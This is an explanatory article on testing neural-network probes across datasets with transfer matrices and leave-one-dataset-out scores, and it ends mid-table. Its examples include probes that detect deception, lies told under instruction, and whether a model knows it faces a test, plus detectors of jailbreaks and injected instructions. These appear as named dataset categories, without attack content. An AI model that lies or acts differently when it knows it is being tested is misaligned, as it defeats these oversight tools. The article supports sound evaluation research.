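# Testing Probes Across Datasets: Transfer Matrices and Leave-One-Dataset-Out Scores

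## Probes, datasets and why a random split is not enough

A probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal activity to find out whether that activity carries information about some property of the input. For example, after a language model processes the sentence "The city of Lima is in Peru", a truth probe uses the model's internal activity to predict whether the sentence is true. Other probes predict sentiment, toxicity or deception.

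The usual way to score a probe is to set aside a random part of the labelled examples, train the probe on the rest, and test it on the part set aside. Probes often get close to perfect scores on such tests but can still fail on a different collection of texts labelled for the same property.

### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token, and this vector is called the hidden state or activation. In Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers, each hidden state has 5,120 numbers. To build a probe, a researcher keeps the model's weights fixed, runs the model over labelled texts, and saves the hidden state for each text at one layer and one token position, often the last token. The label is what the probe has to predict, for instance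 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one.

The name comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who fitted a separate classifier to every layer of image-recognition networks and compared the classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a system. Theirs were linear, and most probes still are. A linear probe computes a score

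$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is a vector of weights of the same length and $b$ is a single number, the bias. The product $w \cdot h$ measures how far the hidden state lies along the direction $w$. If the score is above zero, the probe predicts the positive label.

There are two common ways to find $w$. Logistic regression turns each score into a probability with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and searches for the weights and bias that make the known labels $y_i$ most probable:

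$$\min_{w,b}\; -\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log \sigma(s(h_i)) + (1-y_i)\log(1-\sigma(s(h_i))) \,\big]$$

A difference-in-means probe, or mass-mean probe, needs no search. Its direction runs from the mean hidden state of the negative class to the mean hidden state of the positive class:

$$w = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

A natural choice of $b$ puts the zero point midway between the two means.

Logistic regression and the difference in means can give different directions. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a case in which the model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression tilts $w$ away from the truth direction to cancel interference from the unrelated feature. The tilt helps on that dataset but makes $w$ a poorer estimate of the truth direction. The difference in means avoids the tilt, provided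 that the feature is unrelated to the label in the training data. If the feature is correlated with the label, neither method prevents it from influencing $w$.

### Accuracy and AUROC

Suppose a truth probe gives three true statements the scores 2.1, 0.8 and −0.3, and two false statements the scores 0.4 and −1.5. With a threshold of zero, it classifies three of the five correctly (those scoring 2.1, 0.8 and −1.5), so its accuracy is 60%.

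AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Three true and two false statements make six true-false pairs. The true statement scores higher in five of them, and in the sixth it scores −0.3 while the false one scores 0.4, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means that negatives tend to score above positives.

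If we now subtract 3 from every score, all five fall below the threshold of zero, so the probe labels everything false and accuracy drops to 40%. The AUROC is still 5/6 because it depends only on the order of the scores, which has not changed.

On a new dataset, the hidden states for a new topic or sentence pattern can shift as a group, which moves all the probe's scores together. Low accuracy with high AUROC suggests that the probe's direction still ranks examples well but its threshold is in the wrong place. A high AUROC is of limited help to anyone who has to act on single predictions, because resetting the threshold takes labelled examples from the new dataset.

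### What a random split leaves in place

With 5,120 numbers per hidden state and a few hundred training examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labelling, even a random one. Testing it on a random held-out part of the dataset exposes this memorization. It does not expose reliance on patterns found throughout the dataset, because both parts have the same topics, sentence templates and sources. They also share label bias, so if the annotators had a peculiar idea of what counts as toxic, it affects the labels in both parts.

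The author of a hypothetical dataset about where cities are wrote the true statements from memory, so they all name large cities, and used a gazetteer for the false ones, so they all name small towns. City size is therefore a confound, meaning an attribute other than the label that correlates with the label in this dataset. If a probe relies on city size to predict the label, city size is also a shortcut.

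The arithmetic of the difference in means shows how this happens. Let the model represent truth along a direction $\theta_t$ and city size along a direction $\theta_c$ at right angles to it, each with a plus or minus sign, and let $p$ be the share of statements in which the two signs agree. Then

$$\mu^{+} - \mu^{-} = 2\,\theta_t + 2(2p-1)\,\theta_c$$

When size is unrelated to truth, $p$ is one half and the second term is zero. In the invented dataset, $p$ is 1, so the probe's direction includes the full size component.

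Suppose the model represents size more strongly than truth, so that truth moves the probe's score up or down by 1 and size moves it up or down by 3. True statements about large cities score 4, and false statements about small towns score −4. The dataset contains no other combinations, so no random split can include them. True statements about small towns would score −2 and false statements about large cities would score 2, so a probe with a threshold of zero would misclassify both.

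| Test examples | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen statements from the same dataset | 100% | 1.00 |
| A dataset in which size is unrelated to truth | 50% | 0.75 |
| A dataset in which the true statements name the small towns | 0% | 0.00 |

The first row is an in-distribution score because the test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. The other rows are out-of-distribution scores, measured on a target dataset that differs from the training dataset.

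Real confounds are rarely so complete, but they can be strong and can change sign between datasets. Marks and Tegmark measured one in their own data, the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement. Its correlation with truth was 0.85 for simple statements about cities and −0.63 for the same statements with "not" inserted.

Source is an especially serious confound because datasets are easy to tell apart. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to identify which of twelve image collections a picture came from, and it was right 39% of the time, against 8% by chance. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), Fomin pooled 18 datasets to train probes for malicious prompts such as jailbreaks, and a classifier could identify the source dataset from the language model's raw hidden states 89% of the time. Several of the datasets were entirely malicious and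 several entirely benign, so identifying one of these as the source also gave the label. In cross-validation, which repeats the random split until every example has been in the test part, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.996. It reached 0.997 on the official test sets that came with some of the datasets, because these share their sources with the training data. On datasets left out of training entirely, it reached 0.912.

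In the extreme case, label and source coincide for every example. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, which covered deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning respectively. A linear probe on Qwen3-14B classified the reasoning type with 100% cross-validated accuracy. The researchers then subtracted the part of the hidden states that could be predicted from the source, the number of answer options and the response length, and accuracy fell to 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that format accounts for the entire separation, but the subtraction can't show this. Because source and reasoning type coincide, removing what the source predicts also removes what the reasoning type predicts, so a linear probe would have dropped to chance even if the model did represent reasoning types.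 The safer conclusion is that no split of these 750 questions could show whether the probe detected format or reasoning type.

Separating the confound from the label requires examples in which the two disagree. Devbunova (2026) created such examples in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* for probes that supposedly detect whether a model is facing a test or an ordinary user. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained to distinguish benchmark questions from user prompts of matched length, flagged 98.8% of the benchmark questions as tests and none of the user prompts. When Devbunova had the user prompts rewritten in benchmark format, the probe flagged 94.5% of them.

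### Decoding, transfer and use

A high score on a random split supports the claim that a linear probe can decode the label from the model's hidden states on that dataset. People often also infer that the same direction decodes the label on other datasets and that the model uses this direction when it produces its output, but each of these claims needs separate evidence.

A label can be decodable on two datasets even if they share no direction for it. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separate along the same line as those of the form "x is smaller than y", but in opposite directions. A probe trained separately on each dataset could do well there, but a probe trained on one and tested on the other would tend to score false statements above true ones. In LLaMA-2-70B, the two datasets separated along a common direction. Transfer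 tests, which keep $w$ fixed and change the dataset, can help show whether datasets share a direction.

Probe scores do not show whether the model uses the information a probe finds. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, observes that early work largely assumed it did, although the probe and the model are trained separately and the probe's success reveals only a correlation. To test use, researchers have to change the hidden state and see how the output changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this with a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer deceptively. They broke the hidden states into thousands of component features and ranked these twice, once by alignment with the probe's direction and once by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Deleting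 shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were deleted, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random ones. When they ranked the features on one half of the data and tested on the other, the gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%, so the probe-only features did have some effect on the answers.

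### Where cross-dataset testing came from

Researchers tested classifiers across datasets before language-model probes existed. Torralba and Efros trained car classifiers on each of six image datasets and tested them on the others. Average precision fell from 53.4% when the training and test images came from the same dataset to 27.5% when they came from different ones. Research on domain generalization later formalized the problem, defining a domain as a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one camera. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared training algorithms by training on all domains but one and testing on the one left out. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets into a benchmark that extended such tests to shifts that arise in practice, including shifts in comment toxicity and in the sentiment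 of product reviews. The benchmark includes only shifts that substantially hurt performance. It excludes others, such as sentiment across product categories, so a change of domain does not always cause a drop.

Early tests of probes held out topics. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a truth classifier (a small neural network, so not a linear probe) on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so that it could not just learn what true statements on that topic look like. With hidden states from layer 20 of the model OPT-6.7b, accuracy ranged from 61% on animals to 81% on cities. Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024), in *Dive into the Chasm*, scored linear probes on familiar and unseen topics across eight language models. On unseen topics, the average F1 score (a measure of classification quality, here out of 100) was 0.5 points lower for parts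 of speech and 11 points lower for the stance of an argument. An unseen topic is still a milder test than an unseen dataset. Five of Azaria and Mitchell's six topics came from one procedure, which made false statements by swapping in a value from another row of a table, so any trace of that procedure was in both the training and test data.

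## Building and reading a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix is a table of probe scores with training datasets as rows and target datasets as columns. The cell in row A and column B holds the score that the probe trained on dataset A gets on dataset B. The diagonal cells hold in-distribution scores, since their training and target datasets are the same. For K datasets, the matrix has K² cells, and the K(K−1) off-diagonal cells measure transfer.

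To build one:

1. Collect K datasets whose labels have the same definition.
2. Remove examples that occur in more than one dataset, and split each dataset into training, validation and test parts.
3. Fix the language model, the layer and the token position.
4. Fit one probe on the training part of each dataset, with the same number of examples each time.
5. Score every probe on the test part of every dataset.
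6. Report each cell with an interval.

### One label and no shared examples

If the label changes meaning between datasets, a low score may reflect that change rather than a failure of the probe. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trained probes on models' answers to TriviaQA questions to detect whether the answers were correct. They then tested the probes on PopQA, which asks about obscure and ambiguous names. The models often asked for clarification instead of answering, and the automatic comparison with the reference answer counted these requests as wrong, so the "wrong" label in the PopQA column includes both incorrect answers and requests for clarification.

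The datasets must also code the label the same way. If one dataset marks true statements with 0 and the others mark them with 1, an AUROC of 0.98 appears as 0.02. Conventions do differ in practice. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta et al., 2026), the score is high for texts that follow a rule, while the safety classifiers used for comparison give high scores to violations.

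A probe can score well by memorizing examples if the training part of one dataset shares them with the test part of another. Near-copies cause the same problem, so it is safer to split by question or source than by text. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained lie detectors on transcripts in which each statement appeared 6 to 12 times, and they assigned whole statements to either training or testing. Bhandari and colleagues kept at most one correct and one wrong answer per question in their test sets so that no question dominated the score.

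### Token position and layer

A mismatch in token position can make a probe fail even when the dataset stays the same. Bhandari and colleagues appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer and trained their probes on the hidden state at that word. They then tested these probes on the last token of the answer itself. The probes still scored well above chance on Gemma-2-2b-it, but they scored near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, and no probe scored significantly differently from chance on Qwen2.5-3B.

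Using the last token everywhere does not fully solve this, because the last token's role can differ between datasets. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that "The city of Riga is in Latvia." becomes true or false at the word "Latvia", and that the model need not carry that information to the full stop.

Computing the matrix at every layer and reporting the best one uses the target labels to choose the layer, so the off-diagonal cells no longer show how a probe does on an unlabelled dataset. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measures how much this kind of selection inflates scores for models of brain recordings. When the researchers chose the layer on validation data instead of test data, the best score fell by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case.

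There are several ways to choose a layer without the target:

- Fix it in advance, for example from earlier work on the same model.
- Let each row use the layer with the best validation score on its own training dataset. Bhandari and colleagues did this with TriviaQA and kept the layer for every target. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same approach with five-fold cross-validation.
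- If several labelled datasets are available besides the target $T$, take the layer with the best average over those. This is the rule in *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026):

$$\ell_T = \arg\max_{\ell}\; \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{s \neq T} \text{AUROC}^{\text{val}}_{s,\ell}$$

The same rules apply to the strength of regularization, a penalty on large weights that most implementations of logistic regression include to limit overfitting.

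Even a clean choice of layer raises the score that a useless probe would get. Sadhu and colleagues ran random directions, not fitted to any labels, through their layer selection. On their compliance data, the directions reached an AUROC of 0.714. In published truth and sentiment settings, the directions reached between 0.50 and 0.65, compared with 0.49 to 0.51 without selection. A diagonal score at a selected layer should therefore be compared with the score that random directions reach after layer selection, not with 0.5.

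The probe that scores best on validation data may transfer badly. On Qwen2.5-3B, Bhandari and colleagues' difference-in-means probe had a validation AUROC of 0.54 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.79 for a small neural network. On PopQA, the difference-in-means probe scored 0.67 and the network 0.57. Someone selecting on TriviaQA alone would have picked the network, so 0.57 is the fair estimate of how well their chosen probe transfers to PopQA.

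Choosing with target labels is still useful for showing what is possible. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this oracle selection and ask researchers to say when they use it. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained probes on source data but used target labels to decide which components of the hidden states the probes could use. This raised AUROC by 0.22 and 0.23 on two deception datasets, and the paper presents the result as an upper bound. The use of target labels is easy to miss when it affects only some cells of the matrix. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) chose their layer and probe type by transfer among five truth datasets, so the scores among those five are somewhat optimistic, but the scores on their lying datasets don't have this bias.

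### Equal training sizes

If one row's probe is trained on 5,000 examples and another's on 300, the rows differ in training set size as well as dataset. Torralba and Efros avoided this by training every car classifier on 500 positive and 2,000 negative images.

A larger training set can even lower transfer. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural-network probes to recognize lies that a model told under instruction, then tested them on other types of lie. With 3,000 transcripts and full access to the hidden states, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the type used in training and 0.67 on the others. Transfer scores held steady up to about 560 transcripts and then declined, while in-distribution scores kept rising. The decline was small, between 0.015 and 0.028 on average, and more data improved transfer in two combinations of model and lie type. They tentatively suggest that additional examples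 fit the probe more closely to features of one type of lie.

To make the datasets equal in size, each must be cut to match the smallest. A second matrix that uses all the data shows whether this changes the ranking of the rows.

### AUROC, accuracy and the old threshold

AUROC is the better measure of whether a direction transfers, because it does not depend on the threshold or the share of positive examples. Accuracy at the threshold from the training dataset is more practical, since it measures how often the probe would be right if someone used it unchanged. The two can give very different results. Sadhu and colleagues fitted a probe in each of 20 regulatory domains and tested all 380 ordered pairs. Average AUROC fell only from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains. They also set each threshold to give 5% false positives in its own domain. In other domains, the median false positive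 rate was 7%, but it was at least 26% in the worst 5% of pairs. For Fomin's malicious-prompt probes, the best threshold on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.01 for some left-out datasets and 0.73 for another, so one threshold cannot suit every dataset.

Recentring is a partial repair that needs no target labels. The researcher subtracts the mean hidden state of the target dataset before applying the probe:

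$$s'(h) = w \cdot (h - \mu_{\text{target}})$$

Recentring moves all scores by the same amount, so only accuracy changes. It works if the target dataset is balanced. Suppose positives score 1 on average and negatives −1, so the best threshold is near 0. With equal numbers of each, the mean score is 0, and recentring leaves the threshold at 0. If only 20% of the examples are positive, the mean is −0.6, and a threshold there wrongly flags many negatives.

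Refitting the threshold on a few target labels can help more. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes probes that detect whether a video-language model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. On seven target sets with few positives, accuracy was 23 points lower at the old threshold than at the best one. Refitting only the threshold on eight labelled videos closed 93% of that gap. A matrix can report all three versions if it keeps them separate, because the refitted version uses target labels.

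AUROC should be computed separately for each target dataset and then averaged. A pooled AUROC also compares positives from one dataset with negatives from another, and scores may be shifted between datasets. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), a non-linear probe tested on 29 left-out datasets had a mean AUROC of 0.844 but a pooled AUROC of 0.747.

### Intervals

Under a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.55 on 100 positive and 100 negative test examples has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.47 to 0.63, which includes chance (0.5). With 1,000 of each, the interval is about 0.52 to 0.58. Researchers often use the bootstrap instead. They draw test examples at random with replacement, recompute the AUROC, repeat this many times and report the middle 95% of the results. If several examples share a question, researchers should draw whole questions, keeping each question's examples together.

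These intervals account only for chance in which test examples were drawn. A different training sample would also have produced a different probe, so Goyal and colleagues redrew the split and the training sample eight times and trained with eight random seeds for each draw.

Bhandari and colleagues used a permutation test, which shuffles the labels 1,000 times and counts how often the shuffled AUROC is at least as high as the real one. This test detects only scores above chance, so a cell reliably below 0.5 would come out as "not significant", just like a cell at 0.5. The table should therefore report the AUROC in both cases. Large matrices will also contain some errors by chance. In an 18×18 matrix, about 15 of the 306 transfer cells will have a 95% interval that misses the true value.

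### Reading a small matrix

The following AUROC scores are invented. The margins give the average transfer score for each row and column, leaving out the diagonal.

| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Column mean | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.60 |

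A and B transfer well to each other, but every transfer cell involving C is at 0.55 or below. The diagonal mean of 0.98 and the off-diagonal mean of 0.60 don't show this difference, and together they suggest weak transfer everywhere. Without C, the off-diagonal mean is 0.89. A summary should therefore include more than the two means. *TriLens* (2026), which presents a method for detecting hallucinations, reports a diagonal mean of 0.907 and an off-diagonal mean of 0.848 for its 4×4 matrix. It also reports the best and worst rows (0.863 and 0.826) and that every transfer cell is above 0.79. The last figure lets a reader rule out a failure like the one involving C.

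A row shows how well probes trained on one dataset transfer to the others. B has the best row, but its lead over A comes entirely from column C, where B scores 0.52 and A scores 0.35. With 100 test examples per class, the interval for 0.52 includes chance, so this score does not show that the probe trained on B works on C either.

A column shows how well probes trained on other datasets predict a given dataset. C has the worst column. Its diagonal score of 0.99 shows that its labels are not too noisy and that a linear probe can decode them, so the low scores come from the directions learned on A and B. If the diagonal score had been 0.60, low scores in the rest of the column would be weak evidence of poor transfer.

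Test sets can differ in difficulty, so comparing a row's transfer scores with its diagonal cell can also mislead. When Torralba and Efros trained person classifiers on PASCAL images, average precision was 20.7% on PASCAL and 27.1% on the other datasets. The second score was higher because two of the other datasets were much easier. Comparing scores within a column is safer, since the test examples are the same.

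The invented matrix is nearly symmetric, but real ones often are not. The city example from the previous section shows how asymmetry arises. The probe that relied on city size reached an AUROC of 0.75 on a dataset where size is unrelated to truth. A probe trained on that dataset would use only the truth direction and reach 1.00 on both datasets. The dataset without the shortcut is therefore better to train on, even though both diagonal scores are perfect.

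Cells below 0.5 need separate attention. With 100 test examples per class, the interval for A's score of 0.35 on C is about 0.27 to 0.43, so the probe reliably ranks C's examples the wrong way round. Its direction still carries information about C, and would score 0.65 with the sign reversed. But reversing the sign requires labels from C, so the matrix should show 0.35. Such cells are easy to miss in an average, because 0.35 and 0.65 have the same mean as two scores at chance. Ying and colleagues found a real case at about 0.28, for a probe trained on a dataset in which the prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person and true statements count as lies. A probe they trained on all their datasets together did well on each of them, so a low or reversed cell does not rule out a shared direction.

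### Blocks in a real matrix

A block is a group of datasets, like A and B above, whose probes transfer better within the group than outside it. Sadhu and colleagues published an 11×11 matrix for difference-in-means probes on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They divided the datasets into a compliance family of four (OmniCompliance, which contains regulatory cases, and the three TRIDENT sets on finance, law and medicine) and a safety family of seven, including ToxicChat. The mean score is 0.85 on the diagonal, 0.70 for transfer within a family and 0.53 for transfer across families. They conclude that transfer holds within a family but collapses across families.

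Based on the individual cells, OmniCompliance may fit better with the safety sets than with the TRIDENT sets. The mean AUROC for transfer between OmniCompliance and the TRIDENT sets is only 0.54, compared with 0.69 between OmniCompliance and the safety sets. If OmniCompliance moves to the safety group, the within-group mean is 0.71 and the between-group mean drops to 0.49. Looking for blocks in the scores is therefore worthwhile before averaging over families defined by subject.

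The matrix also has strong asymmetries and reversals. A probe trained on the safety dataset Aegis 1.0 scores 0.875 on OmniCompliance, but a probe trained on OmniCompliance scores only 0.696 on Aegis 1.0. The lowest score, 0.253, is for a probe trained on WildGuard and tested on TRIDENT-finance. The labels may explain some of this, since breaking a regulation is not the same as being unsafe.

### Truth probes on 18 datasets

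*How well do truth probes generalise?*, a LessWrong post by mishajw, reports a much larger test on Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from 2023. The datasets came from three papers on finding truth in hidden states: *Discovering Latent Knowledge*, *Representation Engineering* and *The Geometry of Truth*.

| Source paper | Datasets | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| *Discovering Latent Knowledge* | 8, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions | A text, two choices, and one of them as the answer |
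| *Representation Engineering* | 5, including school science and reading comprehension | A question and an answer, then a phrase about how plausible the answer is |
| *The Geometry of Truth* | 5, including cities, translations and number comparisons | A plain statement |

Every label marks whether the answer or statement is correct. A news-topic dataset fits this definition because each text pairs an article with a topic that may be right or wrong.

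Mishajw fitted probes with eight algorithms at ten of the model's 40 layers, using 400 questions from one of 18 datasets at a time. This gave 1,440 probes. Testing each on up to 2,000 questions from all 18 datasets took about 25,000 evaluations, enough to fill 80 transfer matrices, one for each combination of algorithm and layer. Four of the algorithms, including logistic regression and the difference in means, use the true/false labels to find a direction. The other four find a direction without labels and use them only to decide which end means "true".

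For most datasets, a probe was right if it scored a correct answer above a wrong answer to the same question, so it needed no threshold and chance was 50%. Two datasets had no such pairs, so for those mishajw used the threshold that worked best on the target dataset. The results therefore measure how well a probe's direction transfers, and do not show how well a threshold chosen on the training dataset would have worked.

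To make easy and hard datasets comparable, mishajw divided each accuracy by a reference value for the target dataset. The reference comes from training all 80 combinations of algorithm and layer on the target itself, picking the best on validation data and measuring its accuracy on test data. If $a(p,d)$ is the accuracy of probe $p$ on dataset $d$ and $a^*(d)$ is the reference, then

$$\text{recovered accuracy} = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{a(p,d)}{a^*(d)}\right)$$

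A probe with 76% accuracy on a dataset whose reference is 95% recovers 80%.

One reader asked whether this measure favours weak probes, since a random probe would seem to recover 100%. Mishajw replied that each dataset has a single reference, taken from the best probe, so a random probe would probably do poorly. However, a random probe can still score high on a dataset with a low reference. Chance accuracy is 50%, so a coin flip recovers 80% when the reference is 62.5%. Mishajw wrote that the references looked sensible but published only one of them, 99.3% for a dataset of paired city statements. Subtracting chance from both the probe's accuracy and the reference, $(a - 0.5)/(a^* - 0.5)$, would remove the problem, and Bhandari and colleagues do this with AUROC when they compare reduced probes with full ones. The probe with 76% accuracy would then recover 58% instead of 80%.

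Mishajw compared probes two at a time and ranked them by the number of comparisons they won, because ranking them by their average over all datasets would unfairly include each probe's own training dataset. In the invented matrix, C's probe gets 0.99 in column C, where the others get 0.35 and 0.52. Each comparison used only the datasets on which neither probe had trained. A's and B's probes can therefore be compared only in column C, where B's probe wins. B's probe also beats C's in column A, so it comes first with two wins.

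Probes from the first layers did poorly. From layer 13 on, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the reference accuracy on average. The best probe recovered 92.8% on average. It was a difference-in-means probe trained at layer 21 on dbpedia_14, a dataset about classifying encyclopedia entries by category. Mishajw chose it by its validation results on the same 18 datasets, so 92.8% is what Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call an oracle result, and it is probably a little high for a new dataset. The bias is unlikely to be large, because changing only the algorithm, layer or training dataset gave nearly as good results.

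Linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts the difference in means for correlations between features, did better than the other algorithms in-distribution but clearly worse on other datasets. Mishajw also used TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions with popular but false answers, to check whether the probes only detect likely-sounding text. By this check, 94.6% of the probes that recovered more than 80% detected something beyond likelihood.

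When mishajw combined the results into one 18×18 matrix, the datasets clustered by source paper. Those from *Discovering Latent Knowledge* were the best to train on and the easiest to predict. Those from *Representation Engineering* were better to train on than those from *The Geometry of Truth* but harder to predict. The clusters could mean that the model represents different kinds of truth differently. They could also come from the prompts, since each paper has its own template, and in the *Representation Engineering* datasets the last token comes several words after the answer. Mishajw suggested that probes from the other two papers may have overfitted to the token at which the text becomes true or false. Template, token position and type of question all differ between the papers, so the matrix cannot separate these explanations. Separating them would require testing the same questions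 in each of the three templates.

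## Leave-one-dataset-out scores

Leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) trains a probe on every available dataset except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this with each dataset as the target. For datasets $D_1, \dots, D_K$, each round, or fold, gives a score

$$\text{LODO}_i = M\big(f_{-i},\, D_i\big)$$

where $f_{-i}$ is the probe fitted on the union of all datasets except $D_i$, and $M$ is a metric such as accuracy or AUROC. This takes K probes and gives K scores. The usual summary is their mean, but folds can differ so much that the mean is hard to interpret without the full list.

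A transfer matrix shows how well a probe trained on one dataset does on another. A leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) score estimates how well a probe trained on several datasets together will do on a new one. The two tests can disagree in either direction, as the earlier city-size example shows. Suppose three datasets have equally many statements. In A, the true statements all name large cities. In B, city size is unrelated to truth. In C, the true statements all name small towns. Truth moves the score of a difference-in-means probe up or down by 1, and city size moves it by $3(2\bar p - 1)$, where $\bar p$ is the share of training statements in which size and truth agree (1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C).

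| Target | AUROC after training on one other dataset | AUROC after training on both others (LODO) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 from B, 0.00 from C | 0.00 |
| B | 0.75 from A, 0.75 from C | 1.00 |
| C | 0.00 from A, 1.00 from B | 0.00 |

When B is the target, the shortcuts in A and C cancel, and the probe does better than a probe trained on either dataset alone. When A is the target, $\bar p$ is 0.25, so size moves the score by −1.5, which outweighs the effect of truth. The probe then ranks every pair in the wrong order, although a probe trained on B alone would make no mistakes. A poor LODO score therefore does not rule out that a probe trained on fewer, better-chosen datasets would transfer.

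Some papers use a similar name for a different test. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), a paper on hallucination detection, describes a "leave-one-out procedure" in which each probe trains on a single dataset. A dataset's score is the average score of all the probes trained on other datasets, which is a column mean of a transfer matrix.

### Malicious prompts from 18 datasets

Fomin ran LODO on about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and instructions hidden in emails or other material that an AI agent reads. The benign ones include office emails and ordinary chatbot requests. One dataset had only 114 prompts and the same system prompt as a larger one, so Fomin merged the two, leaving 17 folds. The probes were logistic regressions on the hidden state at the end of the user's message.

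| Model | Cross-validated AUROC | LODO AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin gives the gaps as 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded scores for Qwen-3.5-2B imply 16.9. For the Gemma and Qwen models, Fomin chose the layer by its LODO accuracy, which uses the target labels, so their LODO scores are probably a little too high. The choice of layer can matter a lot, as on Llama-3.1-8B, where LODO accuracy ranged from 71.6% at layer 19 to 82.3% at layer 27. For that model, Fomin used the last layer by default, which scored 81.8%. The best probe on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B was only slightly higher, at 83.0%.

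Six of the datasets come with official test sets, so Fomin could compare a probe that had trained on the same source with one that had not. These results are for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Dataset | Malicious share | Accuracy on official test set | LODO accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
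| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different examples from each dataset, and deepset's test set has only 116, so its gap of 2.5 points could be due to chance. The large gaps are far too large for that. Mosscap and Enron each contain only one class, so a probe can predict the label by recognizing the source, and LODO removes this advantage. That can't explain the gaps for jayavibhav and Qualifire, which contain both classes. Probes trained on those datasets must have learned something else that they did not learn from the other datasets, perhaps a style of attack or the annotators' idea of what counts as malicious.

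The accuracies for all 17 folds vary even more:

| Left-out dataset contains | Accuracy in each fold |
|---|---|
| Both classes | SafeGuard 96.7%, WildJailbreak 78.6%, Qualifire 77.8%, deepset 77.7%, jayavibhav 69.1%, BIPIA 63.1% |
| Only malicious prompts | InjecAgent 98.9%, AdvBench 90.8%, Mosscap 79.4%, LLMail 71.4%, yanismiraoui 55.8%, HarmBench 42.8% |
| Only benign prompts | Dolly 99.6%, OpenOrca 98.0%, SoftAge 95.1%, 10k Prompts 92.4%, Enron 82.6% |

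The type of attack doesn't explain the variation. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet the probe caught 91% of one and 43% of the other. Scores on the same dataset also vary between models. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, while the one on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

### Do shortcuts cause the gap?

A probe can rely on the source of a prompt only if the hidden states contain information about it. Fomin's dataset classifier, mentioned in the first section, identified the source correctly 89% of the time from the raw hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 5.6% by chance. It reached 96.6% on features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts each hidden state into a much longer list of features, few of them active at once. The hidden states therefore contain information about the source, but these results do not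 show that the malicious-prompt probe relies on it.

Fomin then looked at the probe's weights. If a feature is a sign of malicious prompts in general, its weight should stay about the same whichever dataset is missing from the training data. If the feature only helps to recognize one dataset, its weight should collapse without that dataset. The coefficient retention of feature $j$ is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

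where $w_j$ is the feature's weight after training on everything and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight after training without dataset $i$. Here are two invented features and three datasets:

| | Weight with all datasets | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
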